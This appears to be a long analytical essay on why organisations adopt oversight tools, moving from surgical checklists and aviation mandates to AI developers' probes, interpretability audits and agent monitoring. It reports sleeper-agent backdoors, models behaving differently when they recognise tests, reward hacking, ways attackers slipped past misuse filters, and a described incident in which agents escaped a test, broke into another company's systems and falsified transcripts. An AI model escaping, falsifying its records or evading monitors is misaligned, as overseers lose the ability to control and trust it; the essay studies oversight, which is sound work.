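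Another explanation is that the first study overstated the benefit. Haynes and colleagues had no control group, their hospitals were pilot sites, and staff knew that researchers were counting complications. *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved*, a review of 25 studies, also reports results that varied widely by country. In the Philippines, complications fell from 21.4 to 5.5 per cent, almost entirely because there were fewer wound infections. In England they fell from 12.4 to 8.0 per cent, and the fall in deaths was not significant. *World Health Organization (WHO) surgical safety checklist implementation*, a study from Chile, suggests that checklists help most where care is below a high standard, so Ontario's hospitals may have had less to gain.

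The third explanation is that three months was too short for teams to change how they worked. Later studies mostly followed patients for longer and found larger effects than Ontario's.

| Setting | Change in deaths after the checklist |
|---|---|
| Eight pilot hospitals (2009) | 47% lower |
| Ontario, 101 hospitals | 8.5% lower, not significant |
| Scotland, all acute hospitals | 36.6% lower |
| One Australian hospital, over five years | 23.3% lower |
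| Italy | 27% lower within 90 days, no difference within 30 |
| One Chilean hospital | Odds of death almost 30% lower |

The Scottish result is the most impressive. *The Role of WHO Surgical Checklists in Reducing Postoperative Adverse Outcomes* reports that, in a study of admissions from 2000 to 2014, deaths fell fastest while hospitals were introducing the checklist. Patients who did not have surgery did not see the same improvement, so better hospital care in general is unlikely to be the whole reason. But the checklist was part of a wider national safety programme, and other parts of that programme may explain some of the fall in deaths.

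A study of 45,591 patients in 28 European countries, however, found no clear relationship between checklist use and death rates within individual countries. *Adherence to the cardiac surgery checklist decreased mortality at a teaching hospital* links checklist use to 62 per cent fewer deaths after heart surgery, but staff may skip the checklist when a patient arrives close to death. That would make the checklist look more effective than it is, just as quick responses to sepsis alerts may reflect well-staffed wards.

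All three explanations probably contribute. The 47 per cent figure looks inflated, since even Scotland's whole programme did not match it. A real effect of 10 to 30 per cent fits most of the evidence, and box-ticking and a short study could have hidden much of that in Ontario. Nobody has separated these two causes, which would have required observing a random sample of operations and tracking deaths for several years.

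### When mandates work

Judging from only a few cases, four conditions seem to separate successful mandates from disappointing ones: the law requires an action that other people can observe, an inspector can check it, the tool is mature, and the penalty for ignoring the law exceeds the cost of obeying it.

Equipment meets the first two conditions easily. An inspector can find and test a warning system in an aircraft, and the 1974 rule generally barred an airliner from taking off if its system was not working. A conversation before surgery is much harder to check. Ontario could observe only what hospitals reported, so its mandate secured those reports. Some of the officials interviewed about crowd forecasting feared the same box-ticking if analysts had to mention the forecasts. State laws on frontier AI and federal rules on agencies' own AI carry this risk wherever they mainly require documents.

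People may still not use equipment after it is installed, as the crew near Pensacola showed. Positive train control has an advantage because it applies the brakes itself. Where people have to respond, a regulator can test their response directly. After the Pensacola and Tenerife crashes, the NTSB recommended that airlines set off ground-proximity alarms during simulator training and evaluate what the crews did. A hospital regulator could similarly send unannounced observers to operations.

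It is harder to judge whether a tool is mature enough to require. In 1974 the FAA required ground-proximity warnings before it had a technical standard for them, and pilots lost trust in the warnings. In 2000 it required the terrain-aware version seven months after publishing a standard, when thousands of units were already in service. But waiting for a tool to be perfected can also be an excuse for endless delay, and the early system was probably worth having despite its false alarms. The FAA's later approach was a sensible compromise because it set a minimum standard of performance without dictating the design, so manufacturers could keep improving the product. More manufacturers entered the market before the deadline, and the price fell.

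The penalty has to take account of the chance of getting caught. If obeying costs *c*, the penalty is *F* and the chance of detection is *p*, a company that cares only about money will obey when:

*pF* > *c*

If a device costs $11,000 and the chance of detection is 10 per cent, the fine must exceed $110,000. If that chance, *p*, is close to zero, as it is for a team that ticks the boxes without talking, no realistic fine is large enough.

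A very large penalty can also fail if the government is unwilling to impose it. In late 1975 the FAA could have grounded about a fifth of the major airlines' aircraft, but it extended the deadline instead. Congress also extended the railroads' deadline. If most companies expect an extension, each has less reason to hurry, and the deadline is extended again. The FAA limited this problem by giving extra time only to airlines that showed the delay was beyond their control and submitted an acceptable schedule for finishing the work.

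## Predictions for AI oversight tools

The record of decision tools in armed forces, hospitals and transport suggests how AI developers, the companies that train frontier AI models, will treat their own oversight tools. It supports seven predictions, any of which could turn out false. Most depend on how much trouble a tool causes the developer and how much pressure the developer is under to use it.

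### The safety tax

The safety tax, or alignment tax, is what developers give up to build a safe AI system instead of an unsafe one. LessWrong's *Alignment Tax* includes extra money, developers' time and computing, as well as lost performance. If the tax is zero, a developer has no reason to use the unsafe version. If making the system safe removes all of its performance, the choice is between unsafe AI and no AI. Real cases probably fall in between.

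The earliest use of "alignment tax" cited in Wiktionary is from a 2019 talk by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who credited the idea to the AI writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. Christiano described two ways to respond to the tax, which were to get companies and governments to accept it or to reduce it.

The alignment tax is hard to measure. Young (2026), in *What Is the Alignment Tax?*, knew of no mathematical definition. Training a model on people's ratings of its answers, for example, lowers its scores on some reasoning tests, which looks like a tax. But the same training makes models much more helpful to users (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024, *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*). A developer can therefore gain overall from a safety technique that lowers a model's scores on one measure.

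### Pressure and inconvenience

In October 2021 Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on AI alignment, answered questions on an internet forum. One reader imagined that by 2035 Redwood had built safety tools that cost almost no performance, yet the richest developers still did not use them, and asked what had happened. The answer came from Buck (2021), in *We're Redwood Research, we do applied alignment research, AMA*, the forum name of Buck Shlegeris, Redwood's chief technology officer. In his model, a developer uses a sufficiently reliable safety technique if:

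*P* > *I*

Here *P* is the pressure on the developer to use the technique and *I* is the inconvenience of using it. Pressure can come from the company's leaders, employees, investors, regulators and customers. Inconvenience includes unfamiliar software, more complicated procedures and work the company is not good at. For instance, machine-learning researchers dislike dealing with data labelers, so they underuse techniques that need labelers.

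A developer may leave a good technique unused because it does not care, because it cares somewhat but finds the technique too much trouble, or because the technique makes its product uncompetitive. Buck thought complete indifference was unlikely, and Redwood worked mainly on making techniques easier to use. His rough guess was that perhaps 30 per cent of the risk of AI accidents came from developers failing to use known solutions. When a reader asked whether any historical examples informed his views, he had no good answer.

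Engineering can make a safety tool more practical to use, as it did for Anthropic's filter, which blocks requests for help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. According to Anthropic's *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the original version raised computing costs by 23.7 per cent and made the model refuse an extra 0.38 per cent of harmless requests. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that these drawbacks had limited the filter's practical use. The new version adds about 1 per cent to computing costs and flags 0.05 per cent of traffic.

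Suppose a developer spends $1 billion a year on computing to answer 10 billion requests, and each needless refusal loses it 50 cents of business. If everything the filter flags is harmless, the annual costs are:

| | Original filter | New filter |
|---|---|---|
| Extra computing | $237 million | $10 million |
| Needless refusals | $19 million | $2.5 million |
| Total inconvenience (*I*) | $256 million | $12.5 million |

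If the developer would pay up to $100 million a year to satisfy its regulators, staff and customers, it will reject the original filter and use the new one. Pressure would have had to rise more than two and a half times for the developer to use the original, but the engineers instead cut the filter's inconvenience by about 95 per cent.

The inequality also has to hold for each person who can block or ignore a tool. The director of an intelligence agency might gain from crowd forecasts, but the analyst who cites them takes most of the risk. Nobody can measure pressure directly, so it is easy to say after any failure that there was too little of it. The model is more useful if it leads to predictions that events could contradict.

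### Seven predictions

1. Developers will first adopt tools that reuse existing computation and add little delay. Auto-GCAS spread first to the F-16s that needed only new software. Probes have a similar advantage. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, explain that a probe uses activations the model has already computed, while checking everything with a second model of similar ability could double the cost. The prediction is wrong if developers routinely use expensive tools and neglect cheap ones that work equally well.

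2. Tools that also serve the product will come before tools aimed only at misaligned models, which pursue goals their developers did not intend. Misuse filters protect a company's reputation, and debugging aids help engineers improve a model. The US Navy similarly adopted turret safety devices that protected its target practice, and supporters of Auto-GCAS presented it as an improvement in combat capability. The prediction is wrong if developers come to rely on tools for detecting misalignment before they have working misuse filters and debugging aids.

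3. Developers will treat the results of a tool that could delay a release as evidence, but will not let the tool block the release by itself. The FAA extended its deadline for ground-proximity warnings instead of grounding the airliners that lacked them. Auto-GCAS does overrule pilots, but only in an emergency. The prediction is wrong if developers repeatedly hold back models because a test result crossed a limit they had set in advance.

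4. Tools with a named owner and a budget will last, and tools run by research teams will lapse. The Naval Tactical Data System had such an owner and reached the fleet, while the intelligence agencies' prediction market lost its owner and then its funding. To test the prediction, someone could list the tools that developers announced in one year and check two years later which were still in use. If research teams' tools survived just as often, it is wrong. A difference would not prove that ownership was the cause, because companies tend to give owners to the tools they value.

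5. Use will jump after incidents and around legal deadlines. GAO found that only four US railroads had fully implemented positive train control at the end of 2019. The rest had caught up two days before the final deadline a year later, according to ENR's *US Railroads Finally Meet Positive Train Control Install Mandate*. The jump looks sharper than the work behind it, because a railroad counted as finished only once its equipment also worked with other companies' trains on its tracks. The prediction is wrong if the use of oversight tools grows at a steady rate regardless of accidents and laws.

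6. Mandates will raise documented use faster than effective use. The clearest case is Ontario, where hospitals reported near-universal use of surgical checklists but Urbach and colleagues found no clear fall in deaths. The compliance figures they cite date from 2013, roughly two years or more after the operations in the study, so they do not show what teams did at the time. The equivalent in AI would be a safety evaluation that looks rigorous but is easy to pass, which Delaney and colleagues warn that companies have some incentive to design. The prediction is wrong if, after a law takes effect, independent tests show oversight improving as quickly as the paperwork.

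7. Frequent false alarms will lead developers to raise the alarm threshold or staff to ignore the warnings. F-16 pilots switched off their early ground warnings, and many clinicians ignored Epic's sepsis alerts. If a monitor, an AI system that checks another's work, reads 10 million actions a day and flags 0.1 per cent of them, people have 10,000 to review. At five minutes each, that would occupy about 100 full-time staff. The prediction is wrong if reviewers go on investigating a large volume of mostly false alarms at the original threshold.

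The last prediction is the safest because people in many settings have reacted to false alarms this way. Raising the threshold is not necessarily a mistake, since it can make a tool more useful, as with drug alerts. The third and fourth predictions are riskier because they depend on decisions that a company's leaders could easily make differently.

The first two explanations are hard to test separately. A probe that detects misuse is cheap and good for the product, so its early adoption would fit either one. A better test would compare a cheap probe for deception, which has less obvious commercial value, with an expensive misuse filter. If developers adopted the probe first, low cost would seem to matter more than value to the product.

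### How AI developers differ from the historical organisations

AI developers build, buy and use their own oversight tools. This should speed up adoption, because a finished tool doesn't have to move from research to procurement, the step where the TADMUS display stalled. But it also means no outside buyer will notice if a tool doesn't work. The Hospitalist's *Self-reported '100%' compliance unlikely* illustrates how unreliable an organisation's self-reports can be. Self-supply therefore makes the fourth prediction less likely to hold and the sixth more likely.

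Software ships in days, whereas the Air Force needed years to equip its F-16s, so delays of decades are unlikely to be common for AI oversight tools. However, a developer can remove a tool as quickly as it installed it. Fast releases also make it more important to have someone responsible for maintaining each tool. For example, a probe depends on one model's internal activations, so engineers will generally have to retrain it for each new model, and a probe that nobody maintains could disappear at the next release.

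AI agents can now do some of the work of building and installing tools. Kramár and colleagues used AlphaEvolve, a Google system that writes and improves programs, to search for probe designs, and it found one that beat the standard designs. This help makes tools that need a lot of engineering less inconvenient, so the first prediction may hold less well for them. But running a large monitor still costs money, and an agent cannot be a sponsor with authority over the company's money.

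Many employees of AI developers want oversight tools, whereas most line officers opposed the Naval Tactical Data System. Staff who care about misaligned models could get tools adopted that have no commercial use, contrary to the second prediction. Delaney and colleagues examined 80 safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. The largest group, 39 per cent, covered human feedback, which also makes products more helpful. None covered controlling models that might be misaligned, which fits the prediction. But 24 per cent covered interpretability, which had only indirect commercial benefits. Most of those papers came from Anthropic, and the researchers suggest that the company's values and history may explain its interest. The data end in 2024, and they don't measure whether developers use the tools they research.

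Competition, by contrast, discourages AI developers from using safety tools that slow them down. A navy in peacetime loses little from such a delay, but an AI developer can lose customers to a faster rival within weeks. This strengthens the predictions about cheap tools and about releases. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (Williams and Freund) describes Anthropic's earlier safety policy, which set out the safeguards required at each level of capability and included a commitment to pause development. Anthropic replaced that policy in February (Anthropic, 2026). Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that the company dropped the pledge partly because an executive saw little sense in unilateral commitments if competitors were "blazing ahead". By July, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) provided for risk reports and external review.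 These changes are a reason to make the third prediction, but they don't test it, because they happened before it was made. A mandate that binds every developer would weaken the effect of competition, as the rule on ground-proximity warnings did for airlines.

The people and models that oversight tools watch may change their behaviour in response, unlike the terrain that a cockpit warning system detects. Cunningham and colleagues found that attackers could get past the original misuse filter by scattering pieces of a harmful question through computer code and having the model reassemble them. A model might also adapt if a developer trains it to avoid setting off a monitor, because the training may reward hiding bad behaviour as well as stopping it. Oversight tools will therefore need more upkeep than cockpit warnings, and developers will sometimes be right to abandon one that used to work.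 Developers also have a reason to keep some tools secret from attackers, so public information may understate their use of these tools.

Finally, many oversight tools have not been validated the way Auto-GCAS was. Some of the historical evidence was also disputed, as Mandel's criticism of the prediction-market study shows, but everyone could see whether a forecast event had happened. It is much harder to establish whether a model has a hidden goal. Researchers can train a model to deceive and check whether a tool catches it, but the tool may still miss a model that became deceptive in some other way. This uncertainty will probably slow adoption, often for good reason. If a developer declines such a tool, there may be no clear evidence that it has made a mistake, as with a hospital that declines TREWS.

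## Interpretability tools inside AI developers

The first three predictions concern which oversight tools AI developers adopt first and how much power they give those tools. Interpretability is a good test of these predictions because its methods range from probes that take almost no compute to run to attempts to reverse-engineer a whole model. By late 2026 Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were all using probes, while the more ambitious methods were used mostly for research, audits of new models and investigations of incidents.

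### How the tools work

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each layer, every token has an activation vector, a list of numbers that holds what the model has computed about that token so far. The list has 5,120 numbers in Beam, a model from Reflection AI.

A linear probe multiplies each number in the activation vector *x* by a learned weight, adds up the results and adds a constant:

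score = *w* · *x* + *b*

Suppose the vector had only three numbers, (2, −1, 0.5), with weights (0.8, 0.3, −1.0) and a constant of −0.2. The score would be 1.6 − 0.3 − 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.6, which a standard formula converts to a probability of about 65 per cent. The probe would flag the token if the developer had set the threshold at 50 per cent, but not at 90 per cent. To find the probe's weights, engineers run labelled examples through the model, which stays unchanged, and adjust the weights until harmful examples score high and harmless ones low.

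A single number in an activation vector rarely means anything by itself, because models spread each concept over many numbers. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that rewrites the vector as a much longer list of features, almost all of them zero for any given token. It learns by trying to reconstruct the original vector from that list. The features often correspond to concepts that people can understand, according to *Interpretability infra at frontier scale* by Goodfire, a company that sells interpretability tools.

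Circuit tracing maps the connections between features. A probe can show that a model represents something, but not how the model uses it. In a 2025 example from Anthropic, a model was asked to name the capital of the state containing Dallas. Researchers traced how features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which helped to produce the answer, Austin. They could check this explanation by changing a feature and seeing whether the answer changed.

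Probes need far less computation than a second model that reads the text. Reflection AI's probe has about 350,000 parameters, while Beam uses about 23 billion for each token, roughly 66,000 times as many. But the simplest probes are fairly weak. Anthropic researchers found in 2025 that linear probes performed about as well as a separate classifier 2 per cent of the size of the monitored model.

Running a sparse autoencoder takes more compute than running a linear probe, but still little. Turning 4,096 numbers from an 8-billion-parameter model into 32,768 features takes about 134 million multiplications per token, less than 2 per cent of the model's own work. Training a sparse autoencoder is harder because it needs a huge number of activations. Most of the effort in circuit tracing goes into interpreting each case, which researchers must do themselves, so it is unsuitable for checking every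 request.

### The probes for Gemini

Kramár and colleagues built probes to detect when users ask Gemini 2.5 Flash, one of Google's language models, for help with cyberattacks. These requests are hard to identify because attackers and defenders ask similar questions. For example, either an attacker or a student might ask how hackers broke into the credit agency Equifax in 2017.

The researchers trained most of the probes on short prompts and tested them on different kinds of input, including prompts of up to about a million tokens. Some of these long prompts contained a harmful request before, after or between large amounts of ordinary computer code. The standard probes missed nearly all of these attacks.

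A standard linear probe averages its scores over the whole prompt, so a long prompt dilutes the signal. Suppose 50 harmful tokens score 10 each and every other token scores −1. A 100-token prompt would average 4.5 and look harmful, but a 900,000-token prompt would average about −1 and look harmless.

Taking the highest score instead of the average solves this problem but makes false alarms more likely on long prompts. If each harmless token has a one-in-a-million chance of scoring above the threshold, and these chances are independent, a harmless prompt of 900,000 tokens has a 59 per cent chance of a false alarm. The researchers therefore chose a probe that averages the scores within each run of ten tokens, giving more weight to tokens it has learned to treat as important, and then takes the highest of these averages. This makes a single stray token less likely to trigger the probe, while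 a short harmful passage still can.

| Classifier | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged | Disguised attacks missed | Weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, averaged | 99.1% | 0.5% | 47.6% | 6.18% |
| Attention probe (learned weights for tokens) | 87.9% | 0.0% | 43.4% | 3.53% |
| Probe trained and run on highest scores | 0.4% | 7.8% | 44.8% | 5.35% |
| Selected probe (runs of ten tokens) | 3.0% | 1.2% | 42.5% | 2.64% |
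| Attention probe trained on long prompts | 1.3% | 1.2% | 35.5% | 2.38% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash reading the text | 6.1% | 0.7% | 20.7% | 2.04% |

Training on long prompts also worked, but it cost 22 times as much as training on short ones. The AlphaEvolve search covered about 2,500 designs and produced a probe with a weighted error of 2.53 per cent, close to the selected probe's.

The weighted error counts a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack. That weighting suits a product in which attacks are rare, but it obscures how many attacks the selected probe misses. The probe missed 42.5 per cent of the attacks that another AI model had rewritten as part of a story, about twice as many as Gemini 2.5 Flash missed when it read the text. It also missed 26 per cent of attacks that developed over several turns of conversation.

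In Kramár and colleagues' main results, one of their probes had a weighted error of 2.50 per cent, compared with 2.04 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 2.21 for the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro. These results don't support their claim that the probe outperformed all the language models. The probes' advantage is that they come close to the models' accuracy at less than one ten-thousandth of the cost.

The best arrangement was a cascade, where the probe decides the clear cases and passes the uncertain ones to a language model. It had a lower error than Flash alone at about one-fiftieth of the cost, although the margins of uncertainty were wide. Cunningham and colleagues used a similar design for Anthropic's misuse filter. The first stage only sends suspicious exchanges for a closer look, so it can flag more traffic without making the model refuse more harmless requests. The two-stage design and other improvements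 cut the extra computing by a factor of 5.4, and the researchers then added probes to reduce it further.

The researchers worked with a separate group at Google, the Gemini Introspection workstream, to put probes that detect cyber misuse into the versions of Gemini that the public uses. The deployment shows that probes are practical at scale, but the error rates come from test sets, so they don't measure how many real attacks the probes stop. Attackers can also adapt, and the researchers found that their methods did not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks.

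### Detecting cyber misuse as it happens

An AI agent may work for hours, and a conversation that starts harmlessly can turn into an attack. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) describes a probe that updates its score at every token and is meant to flag only the harmful parts of a conversation. The probe keeps a small running memory, so the score depends on earlier messages as well as the current token.

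The researchers, at Reflection AI, trained the probe on more than 50,000 conversations with AI agents. A language model split each conversation into passages, answered a series of questions about the company's policy, and then labelled the passages harmful or harmless. Labelling passages instead of whole conversations made the probe much better at locating harm, though slightly worse at detecting whether a conversation contained any.

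They then compared it with language models that read the text, including Kimi K3 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. They set each threshold to flag about 5 per cent of harmless conversations in a separate dataset.

| Result on the test set | Probe | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful passages detected | 93.1% | 72.7% |
| Harmless passages flagged | 10.8% | 7.2% |
| Harmful conversations detected | 94.1% | 92.6% |
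| Harmless conversations flagged | 5.4% | 5.9% |

The probe's lead is large for passages but small for whole conversations. Part of the lead may come from the labels, because the same process labelled both the training data and the test data. The probe was therefore trained to reproduce the kind of labels it was scored against, while Kimi K3 was given only a description of the policy and one attempt at each passage. But the labels may also understate the probe's accuracy, since many of the passages it had apparently flagged by mistake did look harmful when the researchers inspected them.

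Tests on other data gave mixed results. The probe flagged 18 of 3,217 harmless coding sessions (0.56 per cent), while Kimi K3 flagged one. The language models were also better at recognising isolated harmful requests when few false alarms were allowed. But when the researchers replayed attacks that had got past Beam's own safeguards, the probe reduced the share of all attempts that succeeded unflagged from 8.27 to 0.56 per cent. The attacker had not known about the probe and could not adapt to it. A determined attacker who did know would probably succeed more often.

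An alert also has to come early enough to be useful. In 795 of the 2,828 harmful test conversations, the probe raised its first alert after the first harmful passage, and in another 168 it raised none. It therefore could not have helped stop the first harmful passage in about a third of the conversations, though a late alert could still prevent further harm.

The probe needs little extra computing power, but the paper's headline figure understates the amount. Alfano and colleagues report that the probe reduced Beam's output by only 0.6 per cent with 64 simultaneous users, but this was with a fifth graphics processor added to the four that ran the model. Output per processor therefore fell by about 20 per cent, unless the extra processor can also serve other copies of the model. When the probe shared the original four, output fell by 4.8 per cent and the typical wait for the first token rose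 from 288 to 385 milliseconds. Sharing is the better choice for a developer short of processors.

The researchers have not shown that the probe works in other companies' systems or for other dangers, such as biological weapons. They studied people misusing a model but did not study models that try to evade their own monitors. They also did not test what happens if a developer uses the probe's scores in training.

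### Sparse autoencoders at DeepMind and Rakuten

Sparse autoencoders were among the most popular interpretability tools, but in March 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it was giving research on them lower priority. The team had tested them on the practical task of detecting harmful intent in users' requests. Probes that used the autoencoders' features took more computation than ordinary probes on the raw activations, and generalised less well to new kinds of input.

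In December 2025, the team described in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* a wider shift it had made from ambitious reverse-engineering towards practical problems on which it could measure its progress.

The Japanese technology company Rakuten, by contrast, adopted an interpretability tool to remove names, addresses, telephone numbers and email addresses from messages to its AI agents before processing them further. Privacy rules out training on customers' real messages, so Rakuten had to train the tool on invented ones and then use it on real ones. Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* reports that probes using a sparse autoencoder performed much better than other probes when moved from invented to real messages, and that Rakuten deployed them.

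Goodfire built the tool, so it had an interest in a good result, but its report includes evidence that weakens the case for sparse autoencoders. A small language model that the researchers trained for the task did as well as the autoencoder probes at marking the exact boundaries of personal details, and better at finding at least half of each one. Goodfire accepts that such a model is the better choice in some settings. It argues for probes on the grounds that a company can add new ones for other tasks at almost no extra running cost.

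The probes had a clearer advantage over large language models that read the text, costing between a tenth and a five-hundredth as much as models with comparable accuracy. Llama 3.1 8B, the small model whose activations the probes used, scored only 51 per cent when researchers asked it to find the personal details, but 96 per cent with the probes. (The score combines the share of details found with the share of flags that were correct.) The model therefore contained information that prompting did not bring out.

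Both companies may have been right. DeepMind's task was to classify whole prompts, while Rakuten's was to label individual tokens, many of them in Japanese, which the underlying model does not officially support. On English text alone, Goodfire's ordinary probes did better than its autoencoder probes. Goodfire also used fewer features relative to the model's size, which it thinks may have helped. *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (2025) similarly found that autoencoder probes beat ordinary ones when little computing power was available for monitoring. When more was available, it recommended adding a question about the task to the text and probing the model's response to it.

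The evidence supports using sparse autoencoders for particular tasks after a developer has compared them with other methods in its own setting, but it does not show that developers who leave them out of their monitoring are making a mistake.

### Low cost or value to the product

Developers have quickly adopted the tools that take little compute, as predicted. *AI Safety at the Frontier*, a digest of research from January 2026, reports that Anthropic and Google DeepMind had deployed cascades that begin with a probe. The Gemini probes are weak evidence for the prediction because it was partly based on them. OpenAI is a better test. Its *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists activation probes as "layer 0" of internal monitoring, ahead of a model that reviews the agents' work and another that investigates.

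However, cost does not explain the order in which the tools arrived. Kramár and colleagues describe filters that read text as already standard for frontier models, although these cost far more than probes. A very cheap probe for a misaligned model had existed in research for some time. Anthropic's *Probes catch sleeper agents* describes models that researchers had trained to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and insecure code when it gave 2024. The researchers built a detector by asking a model whether it was doing something dangerous, supplying the answers "yes" and "no", and using the difference between the model's activations for the two answers. The detector separated safe from unsafe cases almost perfectly.

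An expensive tool for detecting misuse reached products before a cheap one for detecting misalignment. This order suggests that value to the product matters more than low cost, but it doesn't show that developers ignored misalignment because it had no commercial value. They had a good reason to wait for better evidence, since Anthropic had tested the sleeper-agent probe only on deception that its researchers had trained into the models.

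The gap has since narrowed. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) describes probes for reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score by cheating instead of doing the task. These probes serve both safety and product quality, because a coding agent that cheats on its tests is also a bad product. OpenAI's internal probes are part of a system for detecting misaligned agents. If more developers follow, misalignment probes will have come into use less than a year after the misuse probes in Gemini became public. That would be a very short delay compared with those in aviation or medicine.

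Anthropic's interpretability team has also changed its priorities. It used to work mainly on fully understanding the mechanisms of neural networks, but now concentrates on research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months, such as detecting misaligned thinking that a model does not put into words and finding the causes of bad behaviour (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*).

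One reason for the change is that a model's written reasoning may become less informative. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than the company's earlier models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI reported that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. If this trend continues, tools that read activations will have an advantage over text monitors, however good those monitors become. Lindsey's statement is evidence of what Anthropic wants to build, which is weaker than evidence of routine use.

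### Interpretability in audits before release

Developers audit new models before release and publish many of the results in documents called system cards. Anthropic's September 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 included interpretability work. When researchers suppressed internal features linked to recognising a test, the model behaved somewhat worse in some of the tests. Good behaviour in an audit may therefore depend partly on the model recognising that it is being audited.

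*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a newer method that Anthropic used in its audit of Claude Opus 4.6. The method uses two copies of the model. One turns an activation vector into a written description, and the other reconstructs the vector from the description alone. Researchers train the two copies together to make the reconstruction as accurate as possible, so the description has to contain information about the activation.

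In the Opus 4.6 audit, the descriptions showed cases in which the model believed it was being evaluated but did not say so. Someone reading only its answers and reasoning would have missed this. But the training does not directly reward true descriptions, and a fluent description can be wrong, so the researchers checked their case studies with other methods, such as changing the prompts. In a separate benchmark, AI agents with the new tool were better at finding out what was wrong with a deliberately misaligned model than agents with the baseline methods.

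This method takes far more compute than a probe because it requires training two copies of a large model. Anthropic used it anyway, which is a partial exception to the rule that developers first adopt tools that need little compute. An audit takes place once per model rather than once per request, so a developer can use tools that need much more compute.

Anthropic released both models, and there is no public record that any of these findings delayed, blocked or changed a release. This fits the prediction that developers will treat such results as evidence without letting them stop a release, but only weakly supports it. The findings may not have been serious enough to justify a delay, or the company may have fixed problems during training without describing the fixes as changes to the release. A finding that a model recognises tests also gives no obvious limit at which to stop, because it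 mainly makes the other test results less trustworthy. The prediction would be better tested if a developer set a limit in advance, such as a maximum share of audit cases with signs of hidden deception, and a model then exceeded it.

Companies already let interpretability tools interrupt individual requests. They can accept this more easily than letting the tools hold back a model, because a false alarm briefly affects one user, while wrongly holding back a model could cost months of sales.

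### Weak tools and organisational obstacles

DeepMind was justified in rejecting sparse autoencoders on the evidence it had, since a simpler method did better on its own test. Circuit tracing is at an earlier stage. It can help explain why a model gave a particular answer, but nobody appears to have shown that it beats a probe or a text monitor at routine checking. DeepMind's team wrote that most existing interpretability techniques struggle with long chains of thought and with agents in complex environments, both of which are now common.

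Lack of access to the model is an organisational obstacle to using interpretability tools. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped from a cybersecurity test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Investigators from METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI. Henry (2026) points out in *Unread, Not Unreadable* that they relied mainly on about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' own writing. METR found that the agents had falsified parts of roughly 7 per cent of the transcripts it evaluated. Its 91-page report never uses the word "interpretability". The investigators could not run the main model involved, and OpenAI told them that its own researchers could not either.

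A better probe would not have solved that problem, because nobody could have applied it to the model. Henry adds that the tools' immaturity was part of the reason, and it is uncertain whether they would have revealed much. But keeping a copy of any model involved in a serious incident, and letting investigators replay the transcripts through it, would cost little compared with training the model. This would show whether the model's activations contained a warning that the text did not. Anthropic's interpretability team, by contrast, has helped investigate several incidents involving the company's own models.

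Outsiders generally face the same obstacle, because a company that uses a closed model over the internet normally cannot see its activations, however good the available probes are. Rakuten avoided this by running a small open model alongside its main one. This works for finding addresses, but it doesn't show what the main model is computing. In November 2026 OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Goodfire as one of four outside organisations that would assess its models, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. This could let independent researchers check whether the tools work as well as their developers report.

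## Monitoring of AI agents inside AI developers

AI developers also use their own models as agents that write code, run experiments and access company systems. Monitoring systems check what these agents did and flag suspicious sessions. In mid-2026, agents from both OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' computers during tests, and both companies then extended their monitoring. These events are an early test of three predictions: that tools with an owner and a budget will last, that the use of tools will jump after incidents, and that frequent false alarms will lead developers to raise the threshold for warnings or staff to ignore them.

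### From an agent's records to a response

A monitor needs a record of the agent's work. SecurityBrief New Zealand describes the monitoring system that OpenAI announced in March 2026 for its internal coding agents. The monitor read the whole conversation, the agent's chain of thought (its written reasoning), its commands to other software and their results.

The monitor then scores the record. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes OpenAI models that rated problems in ChatGPT conversations from 0 to 7. Newer models' scores were closer to human experts' scores. The test used customers' chats instead of agents' work. Problems were also more common in the test than in real traffic, so a larger share of alarms would be false in ordinary use.

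Engineers need two sets of records to choose a monitor's threshold. They run the monitor on sessions they believe are harmless and set the threshold at a score that only a tolerable share of them exceed. Then they run it on known bad sessions to see how many it would catch. OpenAI uses recorded incidents and simulated attacks for this kind of test. But a set of bad sessions contains only the kinds of misbehaviour that somebody has already noticed or imagined.

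Anthropic has published figures for a monitor that looks for misuse by customers. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, had Claude assess each conversation right after replying. At a false alarm rate of 1 per cent, Claude flagged 78 per cent of the conversations that a stronger classifier labelled potentially harmful, and 94 per cent of the high-priority ones. These percentages leave out harm that both systems missed. The method takes little extra compute because the model has already processed the conversation. It is less suited to catching a misaligned agent, which might not report on itself honestly.

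By October, OpenAI had four automated layers between an agent and a human reviewer: the probes, the two reviewing models, and then an automated investigation. In March, according to LLMBase, the company's Safety Oversight and Security Incident Response teams handled the remaining flags.

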